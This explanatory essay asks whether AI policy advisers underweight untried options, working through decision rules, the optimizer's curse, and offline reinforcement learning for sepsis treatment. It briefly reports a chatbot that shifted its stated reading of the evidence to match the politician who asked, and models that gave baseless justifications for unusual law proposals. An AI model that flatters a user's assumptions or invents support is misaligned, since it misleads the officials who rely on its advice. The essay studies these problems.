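# Do AI policy advisers underweight untried options, and how can it be detected?

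## What it means to underweight an untried option

An AI adviser recommends a course of action to a person or body that then decides. Governments, hospitals and firms now consult such systems. Many are chatbots built on language models, which learn from text. Others are agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from actions and their results. Both draw mainly on what people wrote or did before, and that record contains no results for an option nobody has tried. Advisers may therefore give untried options too little weight, but this is hard to detect because caution about the unknown is often right.

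Suppose a city has a fixed yearly budget for keeping low-income tenants in their homes. It could keep funding its rent voucher, which pays the difference between the rent and what a household can afford. Many cities run vouchers, and researchers have followed the families who receive them. The city could instead fund rent insurance, in which tenants pay a small monthly premium and the city covers their rent for half a year if they lose their jobs. Suppose also that no city has tried this. The housing office asks an AI adviser which to fund, and the adviser recommends the voucher.

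That advice may be sound, because the tenants most at risk of losing work would be the most eager to sign up, and a recession could empty the fund if many tenants claimed at once. But an adviser that had weighed those risks would give the office the same recommendation as one that rates any option lower for lacking a track record.

### Four properties that come apart

Rent insurance differs from the voucher in four ways. The city does not already have it, no city has tried it, adopting it requires action while keeping the voucher does not, and hardly anyone has written about it. Any of these differences could have influenced the adviser. People confuse them because they often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

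Parental leave is a real example. Norway has reserved part of its leave for fathers since 1993. Canada's federal scheme had nothing comparable until 2019, when it added weeks that a couple forfeits unless both parents take some leave. An adviser that told a federal official in 2018 that the idea was untested would have been wrong. It was new to federal law, but Norway had been doing it for 25 years and Quebec, which runs its own scheme, for twelve.

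Basic income is close to the reverse. No country has paid every resident a permanent income high enough to live on, though pilots have paid some people for a few years, and the literature on it is enormous. The distinction between action and inaction is also separate from the others. If the city's voucher law expires in December unless the council renews it, doing nothing ends the existing scheme, and keeping it takes a vote.

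| Option | In place here? | Tried anywhere? | Takes action? | Much written about? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a voucher law that is about to expire | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leave reserved for fathers, federal Canada, 2018 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent basic income for a whole country | No | Only in temporary pilots | Yes | Yes |
| Rent insurance, as imagined above | No | No | Yes | No |
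| A village's old water-sharing rule, known only from its council minutes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Strictly, an untried option is an action with no recorded outcomes, but one has to specify whether there are no records anywhere or just none in the data the adviser learned from. For example, one hospital's records may contain no patient who received a certain dose, even though another hospital across town gives it daily.

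Psychologists have identified two related tendencies. Status quo bias is favouring what is already in place over equally good alternatives. Omission bias is favouring inaction even when acting would lead to an equal or better outcome. The economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser made the classic measurement of status quo bias in people in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave each of 486 students one of two versions of a questionnaire, so no student could try to answer both versions consistently. In the neutral version of one question, the student has inherited a sum of money and chooses among four investments. In the other version, the money is already in one of the four, and moving it costs almost nothing.

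Across the questions, students chose an option most often when the wording made it the status quo, and usually least often when the wording made it an alternative to the status quo. The pooled results fit a line. If a share N of students picks an option under neutral wording, about 0.17 + 0.83N pick it as the status quo and 0.83N pick it as an alternative. An even split under neutral wording thus becomes roughly 59 to 41 in favour of the status quo. Unpopular options gain most from being the status quo, so one that 10% of students would choose under neutral wording rises to about 25%.

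Another question asked students to act as a water commissioner and divide scarce water between a town and its farmers. It mentioned how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. Students gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when that figure was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. Some of this influence may be reasonable, since a predecessor's figure can be informative, although the question also supplied data on demand. The students had no money at stake, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the same inertia in real choices of health plans and pension funds. In the debriefings, most students accepted that the group had shown the bias but doubted that they had shown it themselves, so asking decision makers whether they are biased is evidently a poor test.

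Yet the experiment measures only one of the four properties. Shares, bonds and water quotas are all familiar, and the investment question even stated the odds, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat an option with no history. The same gap matters when researchers ask language models to choose between an existing plan and a new one, because a model can favour the existing plan without underweighting untried options in particular.

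### How the two kinds of adviser learn

A language model begins as a program that predicts text. Developers give it a very large collection of documents, split into short pieces called tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, often billions of them, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is called a base model. Given the words "The best way to reduce evictions is", it continues the way similar documents usually do.

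Developers turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, first on examples of good answers. Then people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, a second model is trained to predict those preferences, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that score well. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers can also reward answers that pass an automatic check. Housing policy has no such check, and this training ordinarily doesn't use the results from cities that took the model's advice.

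Whether language models lean towards familiar options has to be tested by experiment, because their training could push them either way. People write a lot about vouchers, but also a lot in praise of innovation, and human raters may prefer safe answers or fresh ones. A lack of precedents also doesn't prevent a model from reasoning about an untried option. It can reason about rent insurance, for example, by combining what economists have written about unemployment insurance with what they have written about who buys insurance.

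Reinforcement learning starts from a different kind of material. Its designers specify states (the situations the agent can meet), actions, and a reward, which is a number scoring what follows. In the housing case a state might be a household's income, arrears and number of children. The actions might be a voucher, a one-off grant or nothing, and the reward one point for each month the family stays housed, less the cost. The agent learns a decision rule that picks an action in each state. One common method estimates a value Q for every pair of state *s* and action *a*:

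$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted reward expected from the best choices afterwards. The agent updates its estimate of this value after it acts and sees the reward. To learn about actions it seldom takes, it needs exploration, which means choosing an option partly to learn from the result.

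Few governments would let a program experiment freely on tenants, so designers often use offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed record of past decisions and outcomes without trying anything new. The rule that produced the record, usually the habits of human caseworkers, is called the behaviour policy. If the caseworkers never gave large families a grant, the record contains no reward for doing so, and the agent has to extrapolate the value of that action. Its estimate may be far too high or far too low. Many methods guard against overestimates with pessimism, which means that the less data there is on an option, the more they lower its estimated value. This deliberately puts untried options at a disadvantage, which can be wise.

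### Where the bias can enter

An adviser underweights an untried option when it gives the option less weight than it warrants, given its expected benefit, its risk and the value of learning about it. The value of learning is easy to forget. A city that tries rent insurance in one district can stop if it fails there, or expand it if it works, and other cities can then copy it. The right weight may still be low, and an adviser that gives the option more than that overweights it.

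An adviser's required premium is the extra expected benefit an untried option must offer before the adviser recommends it over a tried one. Suppose the voucher prevents 100 evictions per million dollars, and the adviser recommends insurance, the untried option, only if it expects insurance to prevent at least 130. The premium is then 30 evictions per million dollars. The added risk of insurance may justify some of that premium, but the value of learning whether insurance works offsets some of the risk. The bias is whatever part of the premium remains unjustified after accounting for both.

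An adviser can underweight an untried option by never raising it, by underestimating its effects, or by estimating them fairly and still not recommending it. Officials now use AI to suggest options, estimate their effects, and recommend among them.

An adviser can underweight an option by never mentioning it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser noted that their questionnaire always spelled out the alternatives, whereas in daily life a person may not even see that there is a choice to make. A reinforcement learning agent can recommend only the actions its designers listed, and the list above did not include rent insurance. A chatbot may leave an option out when someone asks it for ideas. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one to two hours a day with Anthropic's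 chatbot Claude. He has it put his thoughts in order and asks for two or three more ideas, usually over four or five rounds. If those ideas leave out an option, he has to think of it himself. His ministry, however, said in reply to a freedom of information request that he had not used chatbots in his official function.

How the model is asked also matters. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small trial in which a language model drafted a strategy against violent crime. Simulated stakeholders criticised the draft and suggested changes, the model kept the changes that improved overall satisfaction, and the cycle repeated. The resulting strategy was more detailed and closer to the evidence than one the model wrote in response to a single request. But this kind of search works by improving an existing draft, so it may never reach a scheme that looks worse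 than the draft until all its parts are in place.

Thin evidence need not make a model's estimates of a policy's effects too cautious. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) asked six language models for the most likely official justification of each of 15 Romanian law proposals. The three best models averaged above 4.6 out of 5 for closeness to the real memoranda, as scored by another language model. All six did well on standard material, such as laws that carry out EU directives, but gave plausible reasons with no basis for politically unusual proposals. The sample is small, the models are no longer the strongest, and a justification that resembles the government's own is not necessarily good advice. Still, the models made things up where text was scarce, and an adviser that invents support for an unusual proposal could just as well overrate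 it as underrate it.

The amount of text on a subject has little to do with merit. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, from the newsletter freesystems, points out that news organisations increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI companies, while some campaign websites stay open and models take in their content as if it were neutral data.

One well-known anecdote also counts against the view that AI systems are overly cautious, because in it a chatbot predicted that many people would likely welcome a drastic step. Goddard (2026), in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*, quotes *Time* magazine's account of a December 2025 meeting at which President Trump asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that many would likely celebrate, and some did after the capture the following month. The account of Grok's answer relies on one official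 who was present, and predicting the public's reaction is only a small part of judging such an operation.

The remaining case is an adviser that forecasts fairly but still recommends the option with the longer record. The United Arab Emirates will be an interesting place to look for this. In June 2025 its government announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*). On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved a fuller version. Its 32 specialised assistants will analyse policies and laws, assess their likely impact, review international best practice and make recommendations (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, 2026). They will also connect new topics to relevant past Cabinet decisions (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid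 announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE*, 2026). Emirati specialists told the state news agency that the system will support ministers and leave the decisions to people (Al Bayan, *خبراء إماراتيون*, 2026).

Both reviews search for precedent, one abroad and one at home. They are what a government needs for a policy like leave for fathers, because they would find Norway's example. Neither would find a precedent for rent insurance, and it then matters a great deal whether the assistants treat that lack of precedent as missing information or as evidence against the proposal.

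The person asking can also skew the advice. AlgorithmWatch had a chatbot answer two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a centre-left politician and one from that of the conservative Friedrich Merz. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supports. The chatbot said the evidence favoured strong regulation in one reply and weighed against sweeping regulation in the other, each time with medium confidence. The emails differed in both the politician's name and the worries expressed, which were opposite, so the test cannot separate the two influences, and similar changes elsewhere had no such effect. In *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, the political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026) similarly fears that AI could hand leaders back "their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". If a housing office plainly likes its voucher, an AI adviser may recommend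 the voucher for that reason alone, so anyone testing the adviser has to keep the office's preference out of the question.

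## How much weight an untried option deserves: a worked decision

Even setting aside the housing office's preference, an adviser needs a rule for turning an uncertain forecast into a recommendation, and different rules lead to different recommendations. Suppose the city knows from long experience that, of every 100 households at risk of eviction, the voucher keeps 60 in their homes. Rent insurance is untried, so the most anyone can say with confidence is that, for the same money, it would keep between 40 and 90 in their homes.

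### Three rules and three answers

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the economist Charles Manski defines three rules for choosing between policies when the evidence does not show which is better: maximin, expected value and minimax regret.

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. At worst, the voucher houses 60 and insurance houses 40, so the city keeps the voucher. It would do so even if insurance were very likely to house all 100, because maximin ignores better outcomes and how likely they are. Pessimism in learning algorithms is a related rule.

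To maximise expected value, the adviser must assign a probability to each possible success rate. If the adviser treats every rate in the range as equally likely, the average is 65. The city then expects to gain 5 households for every 100 it moves to insurance, so it should move every household. Manski shows that a planner who maximises expected value generally has a reason to split the population only if welfare is not proportional to the number of successes.

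Regret is how much worse the city does than it would have done had it known the truth. The minimax-regret rule is to make the largest possible regret as small as possible. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, applies this rule to a choice between a known policy and a new one whose effect is known only to lie between a lower and an upper limit. Let *b* be the voucher's success rate, *L* and *U* the lower and upper limits on insurance's success rate, and *z* the share of households that the city moves to insurance.

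The first step is to find the largest regret for a given share. If insurance turns out better, the city loses at most (1 − *z*)(*U* − *b*) by having left some households on the voucher. If insurance turns out worse, the city loses at most *z*(*b* − *L*) on the households it moved.

Step two is to choose the share. Moving more households shrinks the possible loss from leaving people on the voucher and enlarges the possible loss from moving them. The larger of these losses is therefore smallest where they are equal:

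$$(1-z)(U-b)=z(b-L)\quad\Rightarrow\quad z=\frac{U-b}{U-L}=\frac{0.9-0.6}{0.9-0.4}=0.6$$

The city should put 60% of the households on insurance.

| Decision | Regret if insurance houses 40 | Regret if insurance houses 90 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the voucher | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Everyone on insurance | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 60% on insurance | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Some cities could not split their tenants this way, and some people would object that similar households deserve the same treatment. Manski replies that a lottery gives everyone the same chance beforehand, and that Americans already accept random tax audits and draft lotteries. He concedes that splitting sometimes fails for physical reasons, since a government can vary its carbon rules from firm to firm, but all the firms share one atmosphere. If the city has to choose a single scheme, minimax regret favours insurance,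 because its largest regret is 20, compared with 30 for the alternative.

Common practice gives untried options less weight. Drug regulators, for example, keep the existing treatment unless a trial rejects the hypothesis that the new one is no better. Manski objects that this approach treats wrongly adopting a treatment as worse than wrongly rejecting one, without justification, and ignores how much harm each mistake does.

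Minimax regret also has problems. It ignores how likely the limits are, so insurance keeps its 60% share even if a success rate near 90 is a remote possibility. The share also depends almost entirely on the limits. Lowering the upper limit from 90 to 70 cuts it to a third. If the city knew nothing about the scheme, the range would run from 0 to 100 and insurance would still get 40%, which seems like a lot. An adviser could apply the formula correctly and still underweight insurance by setting the upper limit too low.

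### What a trial teaches

Suppose now that the council chooses twice, this year and next, instead of once. Suppose also that insurance has worse prospects, with a 30% chance of housing 90 in 100 and a 70% chance of housing 40. Its average is now 55, so a city that maximised expected value for a single year would keep the voucher.

The voucher houses 60 households a year, or 120 over two years. If the city tries insurance in the first year, it expects to house 55. By the second year it knows whether insurance works. If it does, the city keeps it and houses 90, and if it doesn't, the city returns to the voucher and houses 60. The second year's average is therefore 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69, and the expected two-year total is 124. Compared with the voucher, the trial houses an average of 5 fewer households in the first year, but the information it provides lets the city house an average of 9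 more in the second.

A smaller trial would be better still. If the city put only a tenth of the households on insurance and that was enough to show how well it works, the first-year loss would be half a household instead of five, and the total would be 128.5.

If the possible results stay at 90 and 40 and only the odds vary, a full-scale trial is worth running whenever the average for insurance is above 52.5. The premium an adviser may reasonably demand is then minus 7.5 households. An adviser that demanded no premium and recommended whichever scheme had the higher average would still underweight insurance.

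Manski applies minimax regret afresh each year, using new results to recalculate the share of people who get the untried option. In his example, pupils in a school district complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school in four years. The district is considering a summer preparatory course and knows only that the average with the course must lie between 0 and 4. The formula assigns 32.5% of pupils to the course. Each year's results narrow that range, and the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%, when the district learns that the average with the course is 3.1. The district doesn't sacrifice any year's pupils for later ones, because each group gets the best split, by this rule, given what the district knows at the time.

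Some longer sequences of choices have an exact solution, called the Gittins index after the statistician John Gittins. An option's score is the guaranteed payoff that would be just as attractive as trying it, given that one can stop later. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) illustrates this with two boxes. An open box holds 10. A closed box costs 1 to open and is equally likely to hold 14 or nothing, so on its own it is worth 6. The player should still open it, because the 10 will be there if the closed box is empty. The player then ends up with 14 or 10, which averages 12, or 11 after the fee.

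Now add another closed box that also costs 1 to open and has a one in five chance of holding 18. On its own it is worth only 2.6, but the player should open it first because its index is 13, compared with 12 for the box that might hold 14. An option that will probably fail can be the better one to try when the player has a fallback.

Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* gives the index for a sequence of drug treatments in which each success counts for 90% as much as one a step earlier. An untried drug whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% has an expected success rate of 50% but an index of 0.70, so a doctor should try it before a drug with a long record of working 60% of the time. If the new drug fails once, its expected success rate falls to a third and its index to 0.50, and the doctor should switch to the established drug.

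The theorem assumes that an option doesn't change while nobody is using it. Vouchers might change, because landlords could leave the scheme while the city experiments.

### Reasons to give it less

If the landlords leave and the city cannot get them back, the two-year calculation reverses. A full-scale trial of insurance now commits the city to it for both years and houses 110 on average, against 120 with the voucher. By committing early, the city gives up what economists call quasi-option value, which the OECD explains as the value of the information a decision maker gains by delaying an irreversible step. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn in the meantime. If a neighbouring city were testing insurance this year, waiting for its results would house 60 now and 69 next year, 129 in total.

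Irreversibility is a strong reason for caution, but it applies to only some untried options. A trial in one district, with the voucher still running elsewhere, is easy to undo, while some familiar practices, such as felling old forest, are hard to undo.

Another reason concerns the forecasts. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even when each estimate is right on average, because the highest estimate is probably high partly by luck. If three options have equal true value and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of one unit, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by 0.85 units on average. The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced some faulty simulation results, gives an average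 disappointment of 0.54 units when the true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three apart.

Poor measurement makes the problem worse. A reader's comment on the essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of coins. One has a reliable label that reads 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels can be off by almost 20, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who trusts the labels picks the box marked 60 and gets fewer coins than the reliably labeled box holds.

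Rent insurance may resemble the box marked 60, especially if the adviser compared many new schemes and this one came out on top. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, and to rely on the estimate less when it is noisier. Suppose new housing schemes house 55 in 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and a model puts insurance at 70 with a standard error of 10. If both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

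$$55+\frac{5^2}{5^2+10^2}\,(70-55)=58$$

which is below the voucher's 60. With a standard error of 5 it would be 62.5, and insurance would win.

This correction applies to untried options in general, because an estimate with no outcomes behind it is usually noisier. It can raise an estimate as well as lower it. For example, the same formula raises an estimate of 40 to 52. An adviser should make the correction only once. If the average of 65 in the original example already accounted for how new schemes usually turn out, lowering it again for uncertainty would count the same doubt twice.

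Switching to insurance also means paying for staff, software and a reserve fund. Suppose this set-up costs as much as housing 8 households in every 100, and insurance is expected to house 65 a year. After subtracting the set-up cost, insurance loses to the voucher over one year, by 57 to 60, but wins over two, by 122 to 120. Manski (2008) makes a similar exception in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*. When it is unclear which policy is better, minimax regret always splits the population between them, "absent large fixed costs" or ethical objections. In the one-year example, splitting remains the best choice under this rule until the set-up costs more than housing about 11 households in every 100.

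The city would face switching costs with any scheme it does not already have. Canada would have faced them with its leave for fathers in 2018, even though Norway had 25 years of experience with such leave. These costs justify discounting the untried option relative to the city's existing voucher, but not relative to another city's well-tested scheme, which this city would also have to set up from nothing.

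The argument that comes closest to counting against every untried option is associated with Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who defended inherited institutions. Unlike an untried option, a policy that has lasted for decades has been tested by recessions, lawsuits and changes of government, and it may have virtues that nobody has written down.

How much the voucher's survival proves depends on why it lasted, which may be because it houses people or because landlords lobby for it. The city has already measured how many households it houses, so its age is no reason to raise the figure of 60. Its survival is evidence mainly about effects that figure leaves out, such as changes in other tenants' rents, and only if the council would have ended the scheme because of bad effects.

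In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a check for policies that set an amount. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering the voucher seems to believe that its present value is about the best possible, and should explain why. Bostrom and Ord accept that there is often a reason. Here, the council may have adjusted the amount for years in response to results. But insurance is not just a larger or smaller voucher, so the test can't settle whether to try it.

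Burke's argument therefore supports some discount on untried options in general, but the size of the discount depends on how much the existing measurements miss. However, Manski points out in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that deferring to existing policy can stop a society from learning the merits of new policies. If every city discounts insurance because it has no record, insurance will never acquire one.

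How much weight insurance deserves depends on the decision rule. In the original one-year example, with the same range of possible results, maximin gives insurance to no households, minimax regret to 60% and expected value to all of them. Manski accepts that when neither policy is at least as good as the other in every possible case, neither can be called optimal, only reasonable by some stated rule. An adviser that recommends keeping the voucher could therefore be applying maximin correctly or expected value incorrectly. To judge whether the adviser is biased, an evaluator must first specify which rule it should follow and what is at stake, including whether the choice will recur and whether the city can reverse it. The evaluator can then compare the justified premium with the one the adviser requires.

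## Sepsis treatment: advice learned from hospital records

In offline reinforcement learning, designers often set the required premium themselves, as a term in a formula. Research on sepsis shows how they do this and its drawbacks. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. In septic shock, fluids alone cannot restore the pressure. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, and doctors still debate how to balance the two treatments.

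### How the AI Clinician learned

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) introduced the AI Clinician, a research prototype from Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. Newer systems use more elaborate methods, but this one is a good introduction to offline reinforcement learning because each step is simple.

The designers started with the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and used 80% of them for training. They took up to 72 hours of each stay and split it into four-hour steps, each with 48 pieces of information, such as age, heart rate and blood test results. A clustering program grouped steps with similar readings into 750 states. A patient who improves or gets worse moves from one state to another.

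The actions are the 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The lowest level of each is no treatment. To set the other four, the designers ranked the nonzero doses that doctors gave from smallest to largest and split them into four equal-sized groups. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, and there were no other rewards.

Next, the program counted patients to estimate how likely each combination was to move a patient from one state to another. If 40 patients in one state received a certain combination and 10 of them were in a healthier state four hours later, it estimated the probability of that move at 25%. From these probabilities it calculated the value Q of every combination in every state. The discount γ was 0.99, so a late death counted nearly as much as an early one. The learned rule is to give the combination with the highest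 Q.

For safety, the designers discarded every treatment choice that appeared fewer than five times in the records, so the program could choose only among combinations that doctors had used fairly often. It could therefore never recommend a dose missing from the Boston records, because of the designers' rule rather than anything it had learned about such doses.

The AI Clinician's recommendations still differed considerably from what doctors did. When the designers applied it to records from 128 other intensive-care units, it recommended less fluid on average and more vasopressor than patients had received. Doctors there gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the program recommended them 30% of the time. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reported in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that in 513 of the 750 states, more than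 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended combination. In the other 237, only a small minority had chosen it, which shows that an adviser can depart from usual practice without recommending anything new.

### Why unseen treatments look too good

Without a safeguard such as excluding rare doses, a learning algorithm tends to overvalue treatments that doctors rarely tried. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) applied a standard algorithm to similar records, and it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat such patients aggressively, but many die anyway because they are so ill, so the algorithm gave aggressive treatment a low value. The records contained almost no cases in which doctors withheld it, and the algorithm ranked this nearly untried option above the one with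 known bad results.

This happens because the formula for Q takes the maximum over all actions. Suppose that in one state all 25 combinations have a true value of 50, but the records contain enough patients to establish the value of only five. The program has to extrapolate for the other 20. If its estimates are right on average, with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the highest of the 20 will average about 69. The program will usually recommend a combination that nobody gave and overestimate its value by about 19 points.

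The inflated 69 also makes every earlier dose that leads to this state look better, because the value of a dose given four hours earlier includes the value of the best choice now.

This is the optimizer's curse that Smith and Winkler described, but here nothing corrects it. An agent that could experiment would give the overrated dose, see a disappointing result and lower its estimate. An offline agent learns only from existing records, so it never gets that result. Distribution shift, the mismatch between the doses in the records and the doses the new rule would give, therefore does the most damage where the program's estimates most strongly favor departing from the records.

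In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained agents on a Korean registry of stroke patients to choose among six drug treatments. Across about 450 training runs, the agents' estimates of how well their rules would work were 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separate evaluation method. With overestimates this large, this kind of adviser is likely to give untried options too much weight unless it has a safeguard.

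### Three safeguards and a worked example

The simplest safeguard is a lower confidence bound. It ranks each treatment *a* by its recorded average minus a penalty that shrinks as the number of patients *n* grows:

$$\text{score}(a)=\hat{\mu}(a)-\frac{c}{\sqrt{n(a)}}$$

The designer chooses the penalty factor *c*. Suppose doctors gave treatment A to 900 patients, of whom 80% survived, and treatment B to 9 patients, of whom 8 survived. With *c* = 1, A scores 0.80 − 1/30 = 0.77 and B scores 0.89 − 1/3 = 0.56, so A ranks higher.

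B would have lost even if all nine of its patients had survived, because its score would then have been 0.67. The required premium is the difference between the two penalties, 0.3*c*. At *c* = 1, B would have to save 30 more patients in every 100 than A does, which is impossible because A loses only 20. If B's survival rate held steady, B would overtake A after about 70 patients, but it won't get those patients if the adviser keeps recommending A.

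B wins if *c* is below about 0.30. Whether so low a setting is reckless depends on how likely a treatment's score is to exceed its true survival rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, that chance is at most $e^{-2c^2}$, which is 14% at *c* = 1 and 84% at *c* = 0.30. These bounds usually overstate the risk because the inequality has to hold for every possible survival rate, so the 84% figure does not by itself rule out the lower setting. A designer who relies on the inequality can end up demanding a larger premium than the evidence justifies.

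If we add a treatment C that no patient in the records received, it cannot rank first at any setting of *c*. The penalty grows without limit as *n* approaches zero, and even if *c* is zero, the treatment has no survival rate to compare.

The remedy Smith and Winkler proposed, a prior expectation, scores C differently. For survival rates, a Beta(8,2) prior amounts to adding ten imaginary patients to each treatment, eight of whom survive. B then scores 16/19, or 0.84, and A scores 728/910, or 0.80. C has only its imaginary patients, so it also scores 0.80, the same as A, which 900 people have received. With a Beta(9,1) prior, C would come first.

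| Rule | A: 720 of 900 survived | B: 8 of 9 survived | C: never given | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded survival rate | 0.80 | 0.89 | No estimate | B |
| Lower bound, *c* = 1 | 0.77 | 0.56 | No estimate | A |
| Lower bound, *c* = 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.82 | No estimate | B |
| Beta(8,2) prior | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 | B |
| Beta(9,1) prior | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 | C |

The prior has to come from outside the records, such as from laboratory work or trials of similar drugs. If it is too optimistic, patients will die as a result. But it lets the adviser use what people already know about an untried treatment, which a penalty based on patient counts cannot do.

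Counting patients works only if there are few enough states and doses for the same combination to recur. When a neural network takes in the raw measurements, hardly any two patients are identical, and designers need a penalty that does without counts. Kumar and colleagues proposed one in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A later paper, *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), writes each round of learning as a search for the Q that minimises

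$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\hat{\mathcal{T}}^{\pi}\hat{Q}_k(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here *D* is the set of records, μ stands for the actions the program tends to choose, and β for the actions doctors chose. The squared term is the ordinary part of learning and keeps each Q close to its target, which is the observed reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The terms multiplied by α lower the estimated value of actions the program tends to choose and raise that of actions doctors took. For a common dose these two effects largely cancel, and observed outcomes keep the estimate from drifting. For a dose that nobody gave, the α terms only lower the estimate.

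With a large enough α, the value that the program expects from its rule does not exceed the true value. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a formula for the gap between the two, which depends on how far the program's rule π departs from the behaviour policy:

$$\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}$$

If the program always chooses one dose, and doctors gave that dose to a share *p* of similar patients, the sum is 1/*p* − 1. This penalty is 1 unit for a dose that half the patients received, 99 units for a dose that one in a hundred received, and infinite for a dose that nobody received. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the method tends to underestimate values too much in practice.

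Designers can also leave the values alone and limit how far the rule may depart from what doctors did. One version picks the rule that maximises

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)-\lambda\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}$$

The second sum measures the departure from the behaviour policy, and λ sets its price. Developers use a similar penalty to keep a fine-tuned language model close to its starting point. The best rule under this constraint has a neat form:

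$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

The program starts from how often doctors chose each action and gives more weight to actions with higher values. In the example, doctors chose B about 1% of the time. If Q is the recorded survival rate and λ is 0.1, the program chooses B 2.4% of the time. It chooses B more often than A only if λ is below about 0.02. Doctors never chose C, so its starting share is zero and remains zero when multiplied by any weight. The program would therefore never recommend C, even if it were a certain cure.

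### Whether pessimism is the right rule

All these penalties are forms of pessimism, and theorists disagree about how well mathematics justifies it. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2021) analyses an algorithm that subtracts a measure of uncertainty from each estimate. It proves that, in a standard class of problems, the algorithm comes close to the best worst-case guarantee possible with the same data. Because the penalty protects the agent from options that look good by luck, the agent needs good data only on the best course of action.

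In the same year, Xiao and colleagues published *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, whose results are less favorable to pessimism. They studied a simpler problem, choosing once from a fixed number of options with some past results for each. An algorithm can rank the options by their estimates minus a margin for uncertainty (the pessimistic approach), by the estimates alone, or by the estimates plus a margin. They proved that all three are optimal in the worst case, so worst-case performance is no reason to prefer pessimism. They also proved that an algorithm that does as well as possible in one environment must do far worse than necessary in some other.

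The example above shows why. If B's true survival rate is 89%, an adviser that insists on A loses nine extra patients in every hundred. But B's recorded results may have been luck, and if its true rate is 60%, an adviser that trusts the raw figures and recommends B loses 20 extra patients in every hundred. Nine patients on B are too few to rule out either rate.

Xiao and colleagues did find a criterion that favours pessimism. It measures an algorithm's regret relative to how hard it is to estimate the value of the best option from the data. This is reasonable if the doctors who produced the records often chose well. But it gives little penalty for missing an excellent option that has hardly any data, which is the mistake at issue with untried treatments. The mathematical case for pessimism is therefore strongest where usual practice already includes the best treatment.

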